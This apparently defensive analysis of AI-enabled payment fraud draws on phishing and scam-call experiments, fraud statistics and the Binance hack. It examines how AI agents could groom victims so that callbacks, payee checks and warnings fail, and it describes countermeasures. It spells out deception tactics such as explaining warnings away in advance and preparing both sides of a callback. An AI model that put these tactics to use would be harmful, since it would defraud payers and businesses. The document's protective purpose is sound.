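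The 2024 phone experiment came closest to testing out-of-band verification, but only by accident. Of the 116 participants who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting that the call be transferred to a colleague or that the caller email the company's general address. Figueiredo and colleagues call this a callback procedure, but no one made a callback. The AI hung up because the researchers had told it not to insist too much. A real fraudster might have argued, or accepted the transfer and tried the same story on the colleague.

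Without such a test, it is hard to estimate the rate of successful fraud from these results. The 10% of university employees who clicked saw a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise. In a real attack, some of them would have closed the fake website, and others would have entered a password but lost nothing because the bank stopped the payment. The experiments leave out these later chances to stop the fraud, so their success rates overestimate completed fraud.

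These studies could also understate the danger, because ethical limits keep them short and the stakes low. For example, a university would not let researchers spend three months building a romantic relationship with someone and then ask for their savings. Real fraudsters can also contact thousands of people, drop anyone who seems unpromising, and concentrate on those who respond.

### How much fraud involves AI?

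The FBI counted complaints involving AI for the first time in its 2025 figures. It recorded 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million (71%) of the losses, and business email compromise for about $30 million.

Business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $224,000, almost twice the average for all business email compromise complaints. AI may have helped criminals steal larger sums, but companies that lose more are also more likely to investigate and discover that AI was involved.

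Victims' reports probably miss a lot of AI use. The WhatsApp volunteers spent a week talking to an AI and picked it out only after the researchers told them there was one. A fraud victim may never be told. Companies have the same difficulty. Many treasury staff couldn't tell AFP whether they had experienced a deepfake.

Criminals can also use AI in ways that a victim has almost no chance of noticing. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Traffickers had forced many of them to work there. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a suggested reply, or used it to translate and polish their own messages. Because victims were talking to a real person, they would have had little reason to mention AI in a complaint.

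Other errors inflate the FBI's count. A complaint could mention AI because the victim invested in a fake AI trading scheme, even if a person ran the whole fraud. Victims may also mistake a human caller for AI, as listeners did in the test with scam recordings. These errors probably don't offset the hidden use of AI for writing and translation, but nobody knows the true total. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much fraud AI causes, and even a perfect count would include frauds that would have succeeded without AI.

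The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how hard it can be to judge AI's contribution to an attack, even after an investigation. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded a tampered tool. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, met the company's supposed chief executive online, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they stole $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejected the accusation.

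*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) reports that the security executive Ori Segal did not consider the hack an AI attack. Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. In Segal's view, the change was that the victim, rather than the attacker, had AI.

Segal's reading fits the timeline. The attackers had compromised employees' computers before they used the tool, and criminals were running fake job interviews long before AI could help with them. The AI tool may still have been important, because it helped the attackers reach the developers who worked on Binance's wallets. That is evidence about the risk of giving an AI tool access to sensitive systems, but it is only weak evidence about whether AI can persuade people.

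The fake interview is more relevant to persuasion. An engineer who has spoken to several people about a job and met the chief executive has a believable reason to download code. The interview was preparation for the attack, but nobody asked the engineer to make a payment. The attackers moved the money themselves, so a rule about calling suppliers before paying them would not have applied.

### What changes when conversation becomes cheap?

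An AI that is less persuasive than a human fraudster could still increase fraud. If it costs much less to use, it could be more profitable.

In the university phishing experiment, the human expert spent seven minutes on each email and 24.2% of recipients clicked, so each click took about 29 minutes of work. The AI's emails cost about three cents each and 10.4% of recipients clicked, so each click cost about 29 cents. To match that price, the expert would have to work for 60 cents an hour. Czybik and colleagues also report a total budget of $150 for all 3,310 recipients of AI emails, which would raise the matching wage to about 90 cents an hour. Neither estimate includes the work of building the system, which adds less to the cost of each email as the number of emails grows.

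AI's cost advantage was much smaller for phone calls in 2024. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of an AI scam call at $0.39. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the researchers had warned the participants. But the calls lasted less than two minutes on average, so an hour of conversation would have cost almost $13. A criminal could hire people for less than that in many countries. Generating the voice accounted for nearly three quarters of the cost and the language model for less than seven cents per call, so text conversations would have been far cheaper.

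In interviews that ended in 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automating romance scams, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2026 that scam calls were already profitable with several AI models. But AI could still cost more than forced labour, so scam compounds might keep using people for some time.

If AI conversation does become cheaper, the largest change may be that fraudsters can afford long preparation for smaller frauds. The average purchase scam in Britain took £671 in 2025. If one target in 100 pays that amount, a fraudster can spend up to £6.71 on each target without losing money. At £2 an hour for a human operator, that buys a little over three hours of conversation, or 15 minutes a day for about two weeks. At 20p an hour for an AI doing the same work, it buys 15 minutes a day for more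 than four months. The success rate and hourly costs are only illustrative, but a tenfold fall in the hourly cost always buys ten times as much conversation. Fraudsters could then spend as long preparing the buyer of a used car as they now spend preparing someone with a large pension.

AI agents could also change who scam compounds target. The compounds currently drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because each conversation takes up a worker's time. This gives sceptical people some protection. An AI agent could keep talking to them at very little cost, answer each doubt, and wait until they were tired or short of money.

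But syndicates pay for more than conversation. Gressel and colleagues examined a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of staff found victims and built trust with them. The rest included technical staff, money launderers and managers who persuaded victims to hand over large sums. Insiders said syndicates considered the final stage too important to automate. A syndicate that replaced most of its workers with AI would still need mule accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive the money, and it would need more of them if it deceived more people.

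## Does independent confirmation still work when an agent has prepared the person?

Fraudsters who can keep up a conversation for months can start influencing a person long before any check takes place. Without a direct test of how this affects checks, the best approach is to consider what preparation could do to each step of a check. It can stop the payer from asking an honest supplier or bank, or give the payer a reason to disregard their answer, but it doesn't change what the supplier or bank knows. Influencing the payer in these ways is much easier in some frauds than in others.

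### The four conditions as a formula

A check stops a fraud only if all four conditions hold, so its chance of success is a product:

Chance of stopping the fraud = chance that somebody makes the check × chance that it reaches an honest, independent source × chance that the question exposes the lie × chance that the payer acts on the answer

Each chance applies only if the earlier steps succeeded. The last, for example, applies only to payers who have heard a revealing answer from an honest source.

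The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a clerk who receives a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details.

| Step | Unprepared clerk | Prepared clerk | Call, number and outcome fixed by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes the check | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| It reaches an honest, independent source | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| The question exposes the lie | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
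| The payer acts on the answer | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Chance of stopping the fraud | 77% | 20% | 93% |

With the prepared clerk, each step still succeeds more than half the time, but the check as a whole stops only a fifth of frauds. An agent can therefore get most frauds through by making each step moderately less reliable, without talking anyone out of checking altogether.

For the same reason, fixing one step helps less than a company might hope. If the company only makes the call compulsory, the prepared clerk's chance of stopping the fraud rises from 20% to 34%. The 93% in the last column also depends on the clerk asking a good question. If the agent has influenced what the clerk asks, so that the chance of a good question stays at 0.70, the company stops 69% of frauds even after fixing everything else.

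Adding a second check may not help much either. Two unrelated checks that each stop 20% of frauds would together stop 36%. But if the same clerk makes both, the story that undermined the first will probably undermine the second. Apache had a letter, a phone call and a second approver, and all three relied on evidence from the fraudsters.

Nobody can yet fill in the formula with real data, because surveys of callbacks measure policy rather than behaviour. Measuring each step across all payers and multiplying the averages would also be a mistake. Suppose half of all payers pass each step 95% of the time, while the other half, whom a fraudster has prepared, pass each step 50% of the time. The average for a step is 72.5%, and multiplying four of those gives 28%. The check would actually stop 44% of frauds, because most of those who reach the later steps are people the fraudster has not prepared.

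### How a predicted warning loses its force

Fraudsters can make a payer less likely to act on a bad verification result by explaining it in advance. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why.

Suppose a payer thinks there is a 1% chance that a payment is fraudulent, and a name mismatch appears in 80% of frauds and 5% of genuine payments. Out of 10,000 such payments, 100 are fraudulent, and 80 of those produce a mismatch. The 9,900 genuine payments produce another 495 mismatches. A payer who sees a mismatch should therefore put the chance of fraud at 80 in 575, or about 14%.

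Now suppose a caller has told the payer that genuine payments like this one usually produce a mismatch, because the account is new. The table shows how the payer's suspicion changes, again with invented numbers.

| Share of genuine payments the payer expects to mismatch | Genuine mismatches expected | Fraudulent mismatches expected | Suspicion after seeing a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no preparation) | 495 | 80 | 14% |
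| 80% | 7,920 | 80 | 1% |
| 95% | 9,405 | 80 | 0.8% |

In the second row, the payer sees the same warning but learns nothing from it. In the third, the payer expects a mismatch more often if the story is true than if it is false, so the warning is slightly reassuring. The payer's reasoning is sound in every row, but the figure the caller supplied is wrong, since only 5% of genuine payments produce a mismatch.

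A detailed prediction can reassure someone much more. Suppose someone like Ruth, whose caller described each payment screen in advance, starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the caller is a fraudster. She also thinks a real bank employee would get the screens right 95% of the time, but a fraudster only 20% of the time. When the prediction comes true, her estimate of the chance of fraud falls from 20% to 5%. Her mistake is to assume that a fraudster would rarely get the screens right, since any customer of the bank could describe them.

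Philosophers have debated whether it is reasonable to be misled in this way. In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) describes a speaker who makes a claim and warns that the listener will soon meet evidence against it, implying that the evidence is misleading or already accounted for. Begby thinks this warning can protect a false belief even in a reasonable listener, because someone with good reason to trust a speaker's claim also has good reason to trust the speaker's view of the evidence for and against it. Begby calls the manipulative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming".

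Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the prediction itself should make the listener suspicious. If you ask a stranger the time and they say it is two o'clock but warn that others may say four, you should trust them less than if they had just said two. If somebody then tells you it is four, you may have no further reason to change your mind, but only because the warning should already have made you less confident that it is two.

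To apply the same invented percentages to a payment, suppose 80% of fraudsters explain a mismatch in advance, but only 5% of honest payees do. The explanation alone should raise the payer's estimate of the chance of fraud from 1% to 14%. If a mismatch is then equally likely whether or not the payment is fraudulent, seeing one leaves the estimate at 14%. A payer who had heard no prediction would also reach 14% after seeing the mismatch.

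Butzer's argument works very well for someone on the phone to a supposed bank. A real bank has no reason to coach a customer past its own fraud warning, so a caller who does this is not from the bank. The argument is weaker for invoices, because an honest business whose account is in a different name might well tell the customer about the difference.

But Butzer is writing about what people ought to believe, and accepts that the tactic often works as rhetoric. Butzer also accepts that a listener can reasonably dismiss later evidence if they already had good grounds to trust the first speaker more than the next one. Begby thinks the tactic is strongest when the listener has come to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Someone who has talked to an agent every day for three months and then gets a call from a bank employee they have never met is in roughly that position.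 Butzer would still want the listener's confidence to fall a little when the agent predicts the call, but that may not be enough to protect their savings.

The order in which people hear things also matters more than it should. Butzer discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which two equally good experts are each ready to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which one you meet first. It would be irrational to side with one expert just because you met them first. In practice, *Getting to the Target First*, from The Perfect Response, describes how early warnings about a message often make people more resistant to it, an effect it calls inoculation.

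Banks can inoculate people too, by telling customers in advance that a fraudster may predict the warning and explain it away. But fraudsters have better timing, because they can prepare a victim a minute before the warning appears, when the bank's advice may be months old.

### A supplier's changed bank details

Suppose an agent posing as a supplier's accounts contact exchanges friendly emails with a clerk for two months, then asks the clerk to update the supplier's bank details. To stop the clerk from calling to check, it could say that a colleague has already confirmed the change. It could also have mentioned a "new direct line" weeks earlier, so that any call would go to the fraudster. These tactics target the first two conditions, which are the most likely to fail.

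If the clerk rings the supplier's old number and asks about the change, those two months of emails may have little effect. Suppose a supplier denies a fraudulent change 98% of the time and a genuine one only 1% of the time, perhaps because the person who answers hasn't heard about it. A denial would then raise the clerk's estimate of the chance of fraud from 1% to about 50%, which is too high to justify paying a large invoice.

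Preparation can weaken even a clear "no" from an honest source. The agent could try to explain away a denial in advance by saying that head office arranged the change and the local staff may not know yet. If the clerk comes to believe that half of all genuine changes would meet with a denial, a denial raises the clerk's suspicion to only 2%.

This explanation is harder to sustain against a person than against a warning screen, though. The supplier stands to lose the money, so once its staff hear that somebody has asked for the payment to go elsewhere, they have good reason to ring head office and call the clerk back. A clerk who accepted the explanation for a "no match" message would have to keep believing it while someone with the supplier's records disputed it.

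### A supposed call from the bank

When a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank, one conversation with the real bank could expose the lie. Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann (2026), in *Is your bank really calling?*, warn that AI-generated voices and spoofed numbers can make these calls look legitimate. This undermines the first condition, because a victim who believes they are already talking to the bank sees no reason to call it.

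The victim may still go through a name check when making the transfer. That check reaches an honest source, because the receiving bank knows whose account it is. But it fails the fourth condition, because the caller has explained the mismatch in advance. A clearer warning might help with the name check, but it wouldn't get the victim to make a verification call.

Bank impersonation usually involves the least preparation of the three frauds considered here, which makes it easier to disrupt. The caller may have had only an hour with the victim and needs to keep them on the line. If the victim hangs up and reaches the real bank, an employee can look at the account and tell them that nobody from the bank called. The victim has no months-long relationship with the caller that might lead them to doubt the employee.

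Cheap AI conversation could change this. An agent posing as the bank's fraud team might ring every few weeks about minor matters and ask for nothing. By the time it mentioned a "safe account", the customer would know the voice and might trust it more than an unfamiliar employee on the bank's helpline. There seem to be no published cases of this, and the plan would fail if the customer happened to mention the calls to the real bank.

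Public education can protect some customers without an independent check, because they already know what the real bank would tell them. UK Finance (2025) partly credited education campaigns for a 14% fall in impersonation fraud losses in the first half of 2025.

### An investment after months of conversation

Suppose an agent spends four months getting to know someone online, then recommends an investment fund that the fraudsters run. The victim phones the fund, and the person who answers confirms the account details, which are correct. The name on the account also matches. The third condition fails here because neither check can produce an answer that would expose the lie.

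The victim would have to ask someone outside the deal a different question, such as whether the financial regulator has authorised the fund. Even then, the fourth condition may fail, because the agent could have told the victim that regulators are slow to register new funds, or that banks discourage these investments because they want to keep customers' deposits.

Months of conversation can also lower the suspicion a victim starts with. Suppose the victim thinks the chance of fraud is 0.1% instead of 1%. A name mismatch that the agent hadn't explained in advance would then raise suspicion to only 1.6%, instead of 14%. If the agent had explained it, suspicion would stay at 0.1%. A long relationship can therefore make a warning ineffective even if the fraudster doesn't know the warning exists.

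Many people would now ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova argues that fraudsters no longer have to fool people directly if they can fool the AI those people ask for help. An assistant that searches the web might find the fund's own website and reviews planted by its operators. The assistant would be honest but not independent, so the second condition would fail too. An assistant that looked up the regulator's list could still catch the fraud.

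This is the most worrying of the three cases, and it accounts for much of the money lost. Business Quarter reported that investment fraud cost British victims £126.3m in the first half of 2026, more than any other type of APP fraud.

### The case for continued protection

The best argument for optimism is that an honest supplier's "no" doesn't depend on how eloquent the agent is. AI has become much better at conversation, but that doesn't let it change the supplier's account number or the bank's record of whom it called. A callback to a known number therefore avoids the weakness of defences that rely on spotting awkward English or a mechanical voice, which become less effective as AI improves.

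Sceptics can reply that the "no" helps only people who ask for it and believe it. A more persuasive agent can reduce the number who do. This objection is strong for individuals paying on their own, who can skip any check. It is weaker for a company that doesn't let the clerk decide whether to ask or whether to believe the answer, as the 93% in the invented example illustrates.

Fraud data also suggest that independent checks still work. Malicious redirection fell to under a quarter of Britain's APP losses (Payment Expert, 2026) during years when AI tools were spreading. Even City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports a 12% fall in impersonation losses in 2025. If AI had made independent checks useless, these losses should have risen.

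A smaller share of fraud attempts may also be succeeding. In a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, Jonathan Frost and Kamlesh Harry, of the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Successful APP fraud cases rose by only 7% across the industry. If these figures are comparable, the success rate fell by about a third. They may not be, because they cover different institutions and better detection can uncover attempts that banks used to miss. Even a real fall would reflect everything banks do, including monitoring that doesn't involve the customer.

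Both sets of figures mostly describe people deceiving people, sometimes with AI's help. They show that the checks kept working when fraudsters could use AI to polish emails and clone voices. But few fraudsters seem to have been using agents that prepare each victim for months, so we can't infer from these figures how well the checks would work against such agents.

The fall in redirection may also have stopped. Business Quarter doesn't give a redirection total for the first half of 2026, but its figures for purchase, investment and advance fee fraud leave about £90m for romance fraud and redirection together. If romance fraud stayed at its 2025 rate of about £20m per half-year, redirection cost roughly £70m, the same as in an average half of 2025. This estimate depends on a guess about romance fraud, and one flat half-year wouldn't prove that AI agents had begun to defeat the checks.

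Some people close to the data are fairly optimistic. *Fraudsters trying to convince people to ignore 'no match' bank transfer warnings* (Shaw, October 2021) quotes Chris Hemsley, then head of the Payment Systems Regulator, as saying that confirmation of payee had "proven to be an effective way to stop scams". Hemsley's own organisation had just reported that fraudsters were coaching victims to ignore the warnings, so he was judging that the check still worked despite that coaching. His judgement predates today's AI, so it covers only coaching by humans.

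Open Banking (2026) monitors British payments that customers start through third-party services. Banks told it that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally, and that manipulating people was still the main method. This feedback was anecdotal, but if it is right, lessons from older frauds should still apply.

### The case against

Frost and Harry are more worried. They report that malware and remote-access fraud have declined as criminals turn to exploiting human behaviour, and they expect agentic AI to be the next "force multiplier". Their companies sell systems for detecting manipulated customers, so they have an interest in this forecast, but the shift they describe is a problem for independent checks. A separate channel is an excellent defence against malware, which can't move to the customer's other device, but a customer who believes a false story will still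 believe it when they pick up another phone.

Which? goes further and treats the losses as evidence that AI is already making scams more effective. Its policy director, Rocio Concha, said in response to UK Finance's 2026 report that rising losses showed how sophisticated AI-driven scams had become. She pointed especially to transfers within the same bank and to foreign accounts, which Britain's refund rule doesn't cover. That pattern is weak evidence about AI, because even without it criminals would have good reason to move to payments that banks don't have to refund.

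The UK's reporting agency, Report Fraud, recorded a 370% increase in reports that identified AI as having enabled the fraud, according to RUSI. The increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, and some of it may be because people have become much quicker to suspect AI. The figure also doesn't show whether victims had tried to check the story with anyone.

The argument about how fraudsters prepare people is stronger than any of these figures. Human fraudsters already persuade people not to call, and to ignore the results of the checks they do make. An agent could cause more harm without any new ability, just by doing the same things more cheaply. There is a fair case for optimism, since human fraudsters have tried this for years and businesses with good procedures still catch them. But ordinary payment checks were never much use to people groomed into a fraudulent investment.

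An agent could also prepare both parties. Suppose it poses as the customer and tells the supplier in writing that somebody will phone to confirm the supplier's updated details. It separately tells the clerk about the new bank account. The clerk then calls the right number and asks, "Are you happy with the updated details?" The supplier expects this question and says yes. Both people are honest, but the agent has given them different ideas of what the call is about.

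A human fraudster could also influence both the payer and the person who answers the callback, but keeping two long conversations consistent takes time and care, and with AI it takes much less of both. There seem to be no published cases of an agent doing this. If it became common, it would undermine the assumption behind most callbacks that a fraudster who has influenced the payer hasn't also influenced the person who answers.

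The clerk can defeat this version of the trick by asking the supplier to read out its account number from its own records. The supplier will give the old number, which won't match the one in the request. To get past this check, the agent would have to persuade the supplier to read out a stranger's account number as its own, which is far harder than getting it to say yes to something vague.

Even a very good check may not offset a large increase in attempts. If each of ten companies has a 93% chance of stopping a fraud, and their chances are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them pays. A fraudster who can prepare ten clerks for the cost of preparing one can wait for someone to make a mistake instead of finding a way around the callback.

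When a supplier denies a request made in its name, the supplier and its customer both learn that somebody is impersonating it, and they can report the mule account before anyone else pays into it. An agent can start a new conversation cheaply, but the criminals behind it still have to find another account.

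## Which checks hold without relying on what the payer believes?

An agent may convince a clerk that a callback is unnecessary, but this only helps the agent if the clerk can pay without one. A company can program its payment system to refuse any new account until somebody has confirmed it. The callback is then a binding check, meaning that if it fails, the payment stops whatever the payer believes or wants. Companies, families and banks can take some decisions away from the person a fraudster has been talking to, although the fraudster may then try to deceive someone else.

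### Rules that a company's software can enforce

A callback only works if it goes to the supplier's real phone number, so that number needs protecting first. When a company registers a supplier, it can record a contact and a phone number and lock both. Staff who deal with the supplier can't edit them, and a colleague in another team changes them only after reaching the supplier on the old number. This would probably have stopped the fraudster in McGrathNicol's case from changing the supplier's contact details. It also protects against an agent that mentions a "new direct line" weeks in advance, because the system still shows the old number even if the clerk believes the new one is real.

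Honest suppliers change their phone numbers and staff too, and somebody has to process each change. If the old number no longer works, the company needs a slower route, such as a letter to the supplier's registered address. A lock also doesn't help if a fraudster posed as the supplier at registration, because it preserves the details entered then.

Even if the software keeps a new bank account inactive until someone records a callback, a hurried employee might record a call that never took place. To prevent this, the company can assign the callback to someone who hasn't seen the requested account number. That person asks the supplier which account to pay and types in the answer, and the software compares it with the request. If the numbers differ, the account stays inactive, however good the agent's explanation was.

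This procedure needs an open question, "What account should we pay?", because a contact who is asked "Is this account right?" could carelessly say yes and release the payment. If the contact guesses or misreads the number when answering the open question, it will almost certainly not match the fraudster's account, so the payment will stop.

Open questions cause some delays, because the person who answers may not have the number to hand, and a misheard digit looks like fraud until somebody calls again. A contact could also read the number from an emailed invoice that the fraudster has altered. AFP reports that 39% of organisations still receive genuine emails that fraudsters have intercepted, so the caller should ask the contact to read the number from a bank statement. No wording of the question will help if the call reaches the fraudster.

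A second approver is most useful if they took no part in the conversation. They should see the old and new account numbers, the result of the name check and the record of the callback, but not the emails. The agent may have spent two months befriending the clerk and explaining why the account name won't match. The approver hasn't heard the explanation, so the mismatch still looks suspicious to them. The approver also needs some evidence that didn't come from the requester, which Apache's second approver lacked.

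The agent could contact the approver as well. AFP's respondents described phone calls from people seeking information about company structure, finance staff and payment processes. Such calls could reveal who approves what. A company can make this harder by choosing the approver at random from a group after each request arrives. An agent could still approach the whole group, since conversation takes it little effort, but every approach risks exposure. If each employee independently has a 10% chance of reporting an odd contact, an agent that approaches ten of them has a 65% chance of being reported at least once.

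None of these rules holds if a senior manager can waive it, since the fraudster may have deceived the manager too. Treasurers seem to trust senior sign-off less than callbacks. About 15% of AFP's respondents rated senior sign-off "somewhat effective" or worse, compared with 6% for callbacks. A company can ask its bank to require two people's approval for new payees, so that no manager can switch the rule off alone.

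Finally, a company can impose a waiting period, such as three days, between registering a new account and paying into it. This makes false urgency less useful to a fraudster. AFP recommends setting standard turnaround times and looking closely at emergency payments. The delay mainly hurts honest suppliers who need their money sooner.

A patient agent can get around a simple delay by asking for the change three weeks before the invoice is due. The delay is more useful if the company's software notifies the supplier, through the old contact details, as soon as anyone requests a change. The supplier then has three days to object even if the clerk never calls. Since a fraudster may control the supplier's mailbox, the notice should also go by text or post.

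The case for these company rules is based on reasoning from individual frauds, since AFP's ratings are opinions rather than outcomes. The argument is strongest for the software rules because they still work when the clerk is completely convinced. A written policy that the clerk can ignore protects much less against an agent that has spent months giving the clerk reasons to ignore it.

### Code words for families and small firms

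Families have no payment software, but they can agree on a code word and a rule that nobody sends money without hearing it. If a caller with a daughter's voice says she has had an accident and needs £2,000, her father asks for the word. A cloned voice and a spoofed number don't help the caller answer. The same rule suits a firm with an owner and one bookkeeper, where there may be nobody else to approve a payment.

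The rule has to cover what happens when the caller can't answer. A fraudster might say that the daughter has hit her head and can't remember the word. If her father then decides whether to believe this, the check depends on his judgement again. Under a better rule, he hangs up and rings her usual number, however upset the caller sounds.

A fraudster could also learn the word, for example by posing as the daughter and asking her mother to remind her of it. Family members should therefore never reveal it to someone who has called them. They should also never send it in a message, because anyone who takes over a phone can search its old messages for the word. In AFP's figures on mobile fraud, 36% of organisations had received a fraudulent text from a compromised phone with a known number.

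There is some evidence that people like the idea of code words, but little on whether they remember them under pressure. Participants in the small experiment with cloned voices of friends and relatives saw a code word as the only immediate defence, but the researchers didn't test one. Among companies, 22% of AFP's respondents rated passcodes "somewhat effective" or worse. Families might remember their code word better if they used it for every request for money, including small genuine ones.

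A code word can confirm who is calling but not whether their story is true. It can't expose a scammer whom the victim knows only as an online partner, because the scammer isn't impersonating anyone the victim already knew. An AI agent could even suggest a code word early in the relationship so that later calls from a new number seem authentic.

### Controls at the receiving bank

The receiving bank has usually never spoken to the victim, so what the fraudster told the victim cannot affect its judgement. The bank can look at activity in the account. A mule account might be newly opened, receive money from several strangers and send it on within minutes. This pattern can appear whether the victims thought they were paying a solicitor or investing in a fund. Controls on receiving accounts can therefore catch malicious payees, whom a callback would not expose.

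The British refund rule strengthened the business case for these controls, because receiving banks now pay half of reimbursed losses. One large bank told Frontier Economics that it had always tried to limit mule activity, but the 50:50 split gave staff "greater ammunition" when asking for money. The bank installed a new system for monitoring incoming payments, and said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at the same time as another large project.

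Other firms introduced models to screen people applying for accounts, and froze suspicious accounts faster. Some bought information from scam-baiters, who pose as victims to get fraudsters to reveal their account numbers. Several focused more on second-generation mules, who receive money from other mules instead of directly from victims. Measures to stop money leaving an account were less common than measures to detect it arriving. Receiving banks returned at least some of the money in 28% of claims.

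Outcome data exist for these controls, but they don't isolate the controls' effect. According to Frontier Economics, before the rule, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. The rate then fell by more than half at each of the five worst receivers. But outgoing fraud also fell by 43% to 88% at the five worst senders. A payment that the sending bank stops never reaches a mule account, so better controls at sending banks would reduce incoming fraud too.

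Frontier Economics estimates that the refund rule costs sending and receiving firms an extra £31 million to £42 million a year for fraud detection and prevention. With administration, the total is £44 million to £56 million, compared with a £73 million annual fall in scam losses. The firms found it hard to separate these costs from spending they would have needed anyway.

A mule account that looks normal is the main weak point. If a student sells access to an account they have used for three years, the fraudster gets a genuine name and a history of ordinary spending. Fraudsters can also open accounts with invented identities. In UK Finance's annual report, Frost and Harry say criminals get past banks' controls using deepfakes and "selfie injections", which feed false images into an identity check.

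Closing an account may only move the problem to another bank. A smaller firm told Frontier Economics that suspected fraudsters it blocked opened accounts elsewhere, and the firm called the process "endless". Banks could warn each other, but efforts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled. UK Finance says its members' data showed 12,438 money mules disrupted in 2025, but we can't tell how much difference this made without knowing how many others were operating.

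Fraudsters can also coach the mule, the account holder who moves the stolen money. Some mules don't know that the money is stolen. A woman might believe she is forwarding payments for her online partner's business, and sincerely tell her bank so. The receiving bank avoids coached answers only while it relies on its own records, because any explanation it gets from the account holder may have come from the fraudster.

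Innocent people can have unusual accounts too. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, tested detection on 1.8 million simulated accounts. About 1% belonged to money-laundering schemes, and the models flagged the riskiest 1%. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. Since there were as many flags as illicit accounts, the other 56% of flagged accounts must have been innocent. Freezing that many innocent people's accounts could leave thousands unable to pay their rent.

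Adding analysis from across the payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts, and 26% more when the laundering pattern was new. The models did best when they could learn from confirmed past cases, so criminals would still gain an advantage by changing methods. The experiment left out business accounts. The results support sharing information between banks, but not automatically freezing every account that a model flags.

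### Signals from the phone network

When a fraudster is coaching a victim by phone, phone network data provides evidence of the call even if the victim lies about it. A bank with access to that data could have seen that Miss Z was on another call when she said she wasn't.

In Britain, banks can get this information through a service called Scam Signal. According to Telefónica's *Scam Signal API*, a bank can use network data to check during a transaction whether the customer is on a call, how long it has lasted and who called whom. A long incoming call during a large transfer is a warning sign. The bank can then question, delay or block the payment.

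GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025), a case study by the mobile industry's trade body, says the service covers 85% of British mobile users. It quotes a consultant at FICO, which builds the signal into its fraud software, who says the signal improves detection by "up to 40%" with three false alarms for each real fraud. These are limited outcome figures, and they come from a company that sells the service. The 40% is a best case, and the case study doesn't report how much money banks stopped.

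Australia's Commonwealth Bank (2023) announced a similar pilot with the phone company Telstra. Based on simulations rather than stopped payments, it estimated that the system might save customers A$15 million to A$20 million. Commonwealth Bank (2024) added landlines, which increased potential coverage by 25%. This closed one gap, because a fraudster could previously keep the victim talking on a landline while the victim paid by mobile.

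Call signals have other gaps. The fraudster can hang up before the victim pays, or use an internet call that the network may not recognise as a phone call. An agent that has spent four months messaging an investor doesn't need to be on the phone when the payment goes out. Call signals are good evidence of live coaching, but they can miss a victim who was prepared earlier.

Phones can detect some suspicious calls themselves. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number. The user has to wait 30 seconds but can then continue, so the warning isn't a binding check. Google says thousands of people ended calls during the British pilot, but gives no comparison group or count of those who continued. A fraudster could also avoid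 the warning by getting the victim to save the number as a contact.

### How many honest payments would a signal interrupt?

Scam payments are so rare that even a good signal produces many false alarms. Frontier Economics' average of 34,700 scam payments a month comes to about 416,000 a year. Pay.UK's *Payment Statistics November 2025* (2025) recorded 5.49 billion Faster Payments over 12 months, so roughly one payment in 13,000 was a scam. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the scam count excludes scams that victims took more than three months to report.

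Suppose 1,000 of 13 million payments are scams, and that, using invented rates, 40% of scam payments and 1% of genuine ones happen during a call from an unknown number. Suppose also that, among payments made during such calls, 90% of the scams and 2% of the genuine ones go to a new payee.

| What the bank flags | Scams flagged | Genuine payments flagged | False alarms per scam |
|---|---|---|---|
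| Every payment during such a call | 400 | 130,000 | 325 |
| Only those that also go to a new payee | 360 | 2,600 | 7 |

Scam payments are 40 times as likely as genuine ones to be made during a suspicious call, but the call alone is far too weak a reason to refuse a payment. Adding one more fact removes 98% of the false alarms and loses only a tenth of the detected scams. Banks therefore need to combine evidence of a suspicious call with what they know about the payment and the receiving account.

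Seven false alarms per scam is close to what the industry reports. *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) describes a trial that analysed payments across banks and increased fraud detection by an average of 40%, with five false alarms for each real fraud. The £112 million is the amount of fraud the system is projected to detect in a year, and banks would still have to stop those payments.

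At the rates in the example, British banks would flag about 150,000 scam payments a year and 1.1 million genuine ones. Refusing them all would be hard to justify. If a bank asks each customer whether the payment is genuine, a false alarm takes an honest customer only a minute, but a coached victim can still say yes. A bank could instead hold the payment until an hour after the call ends, without asking the customer anything. Most honest customers could tolerate the delay, and the fraudster could not finish the theft during the call. But an AI agent can call back an hour later, so the bank would need to use the time to investigate the receiving account.
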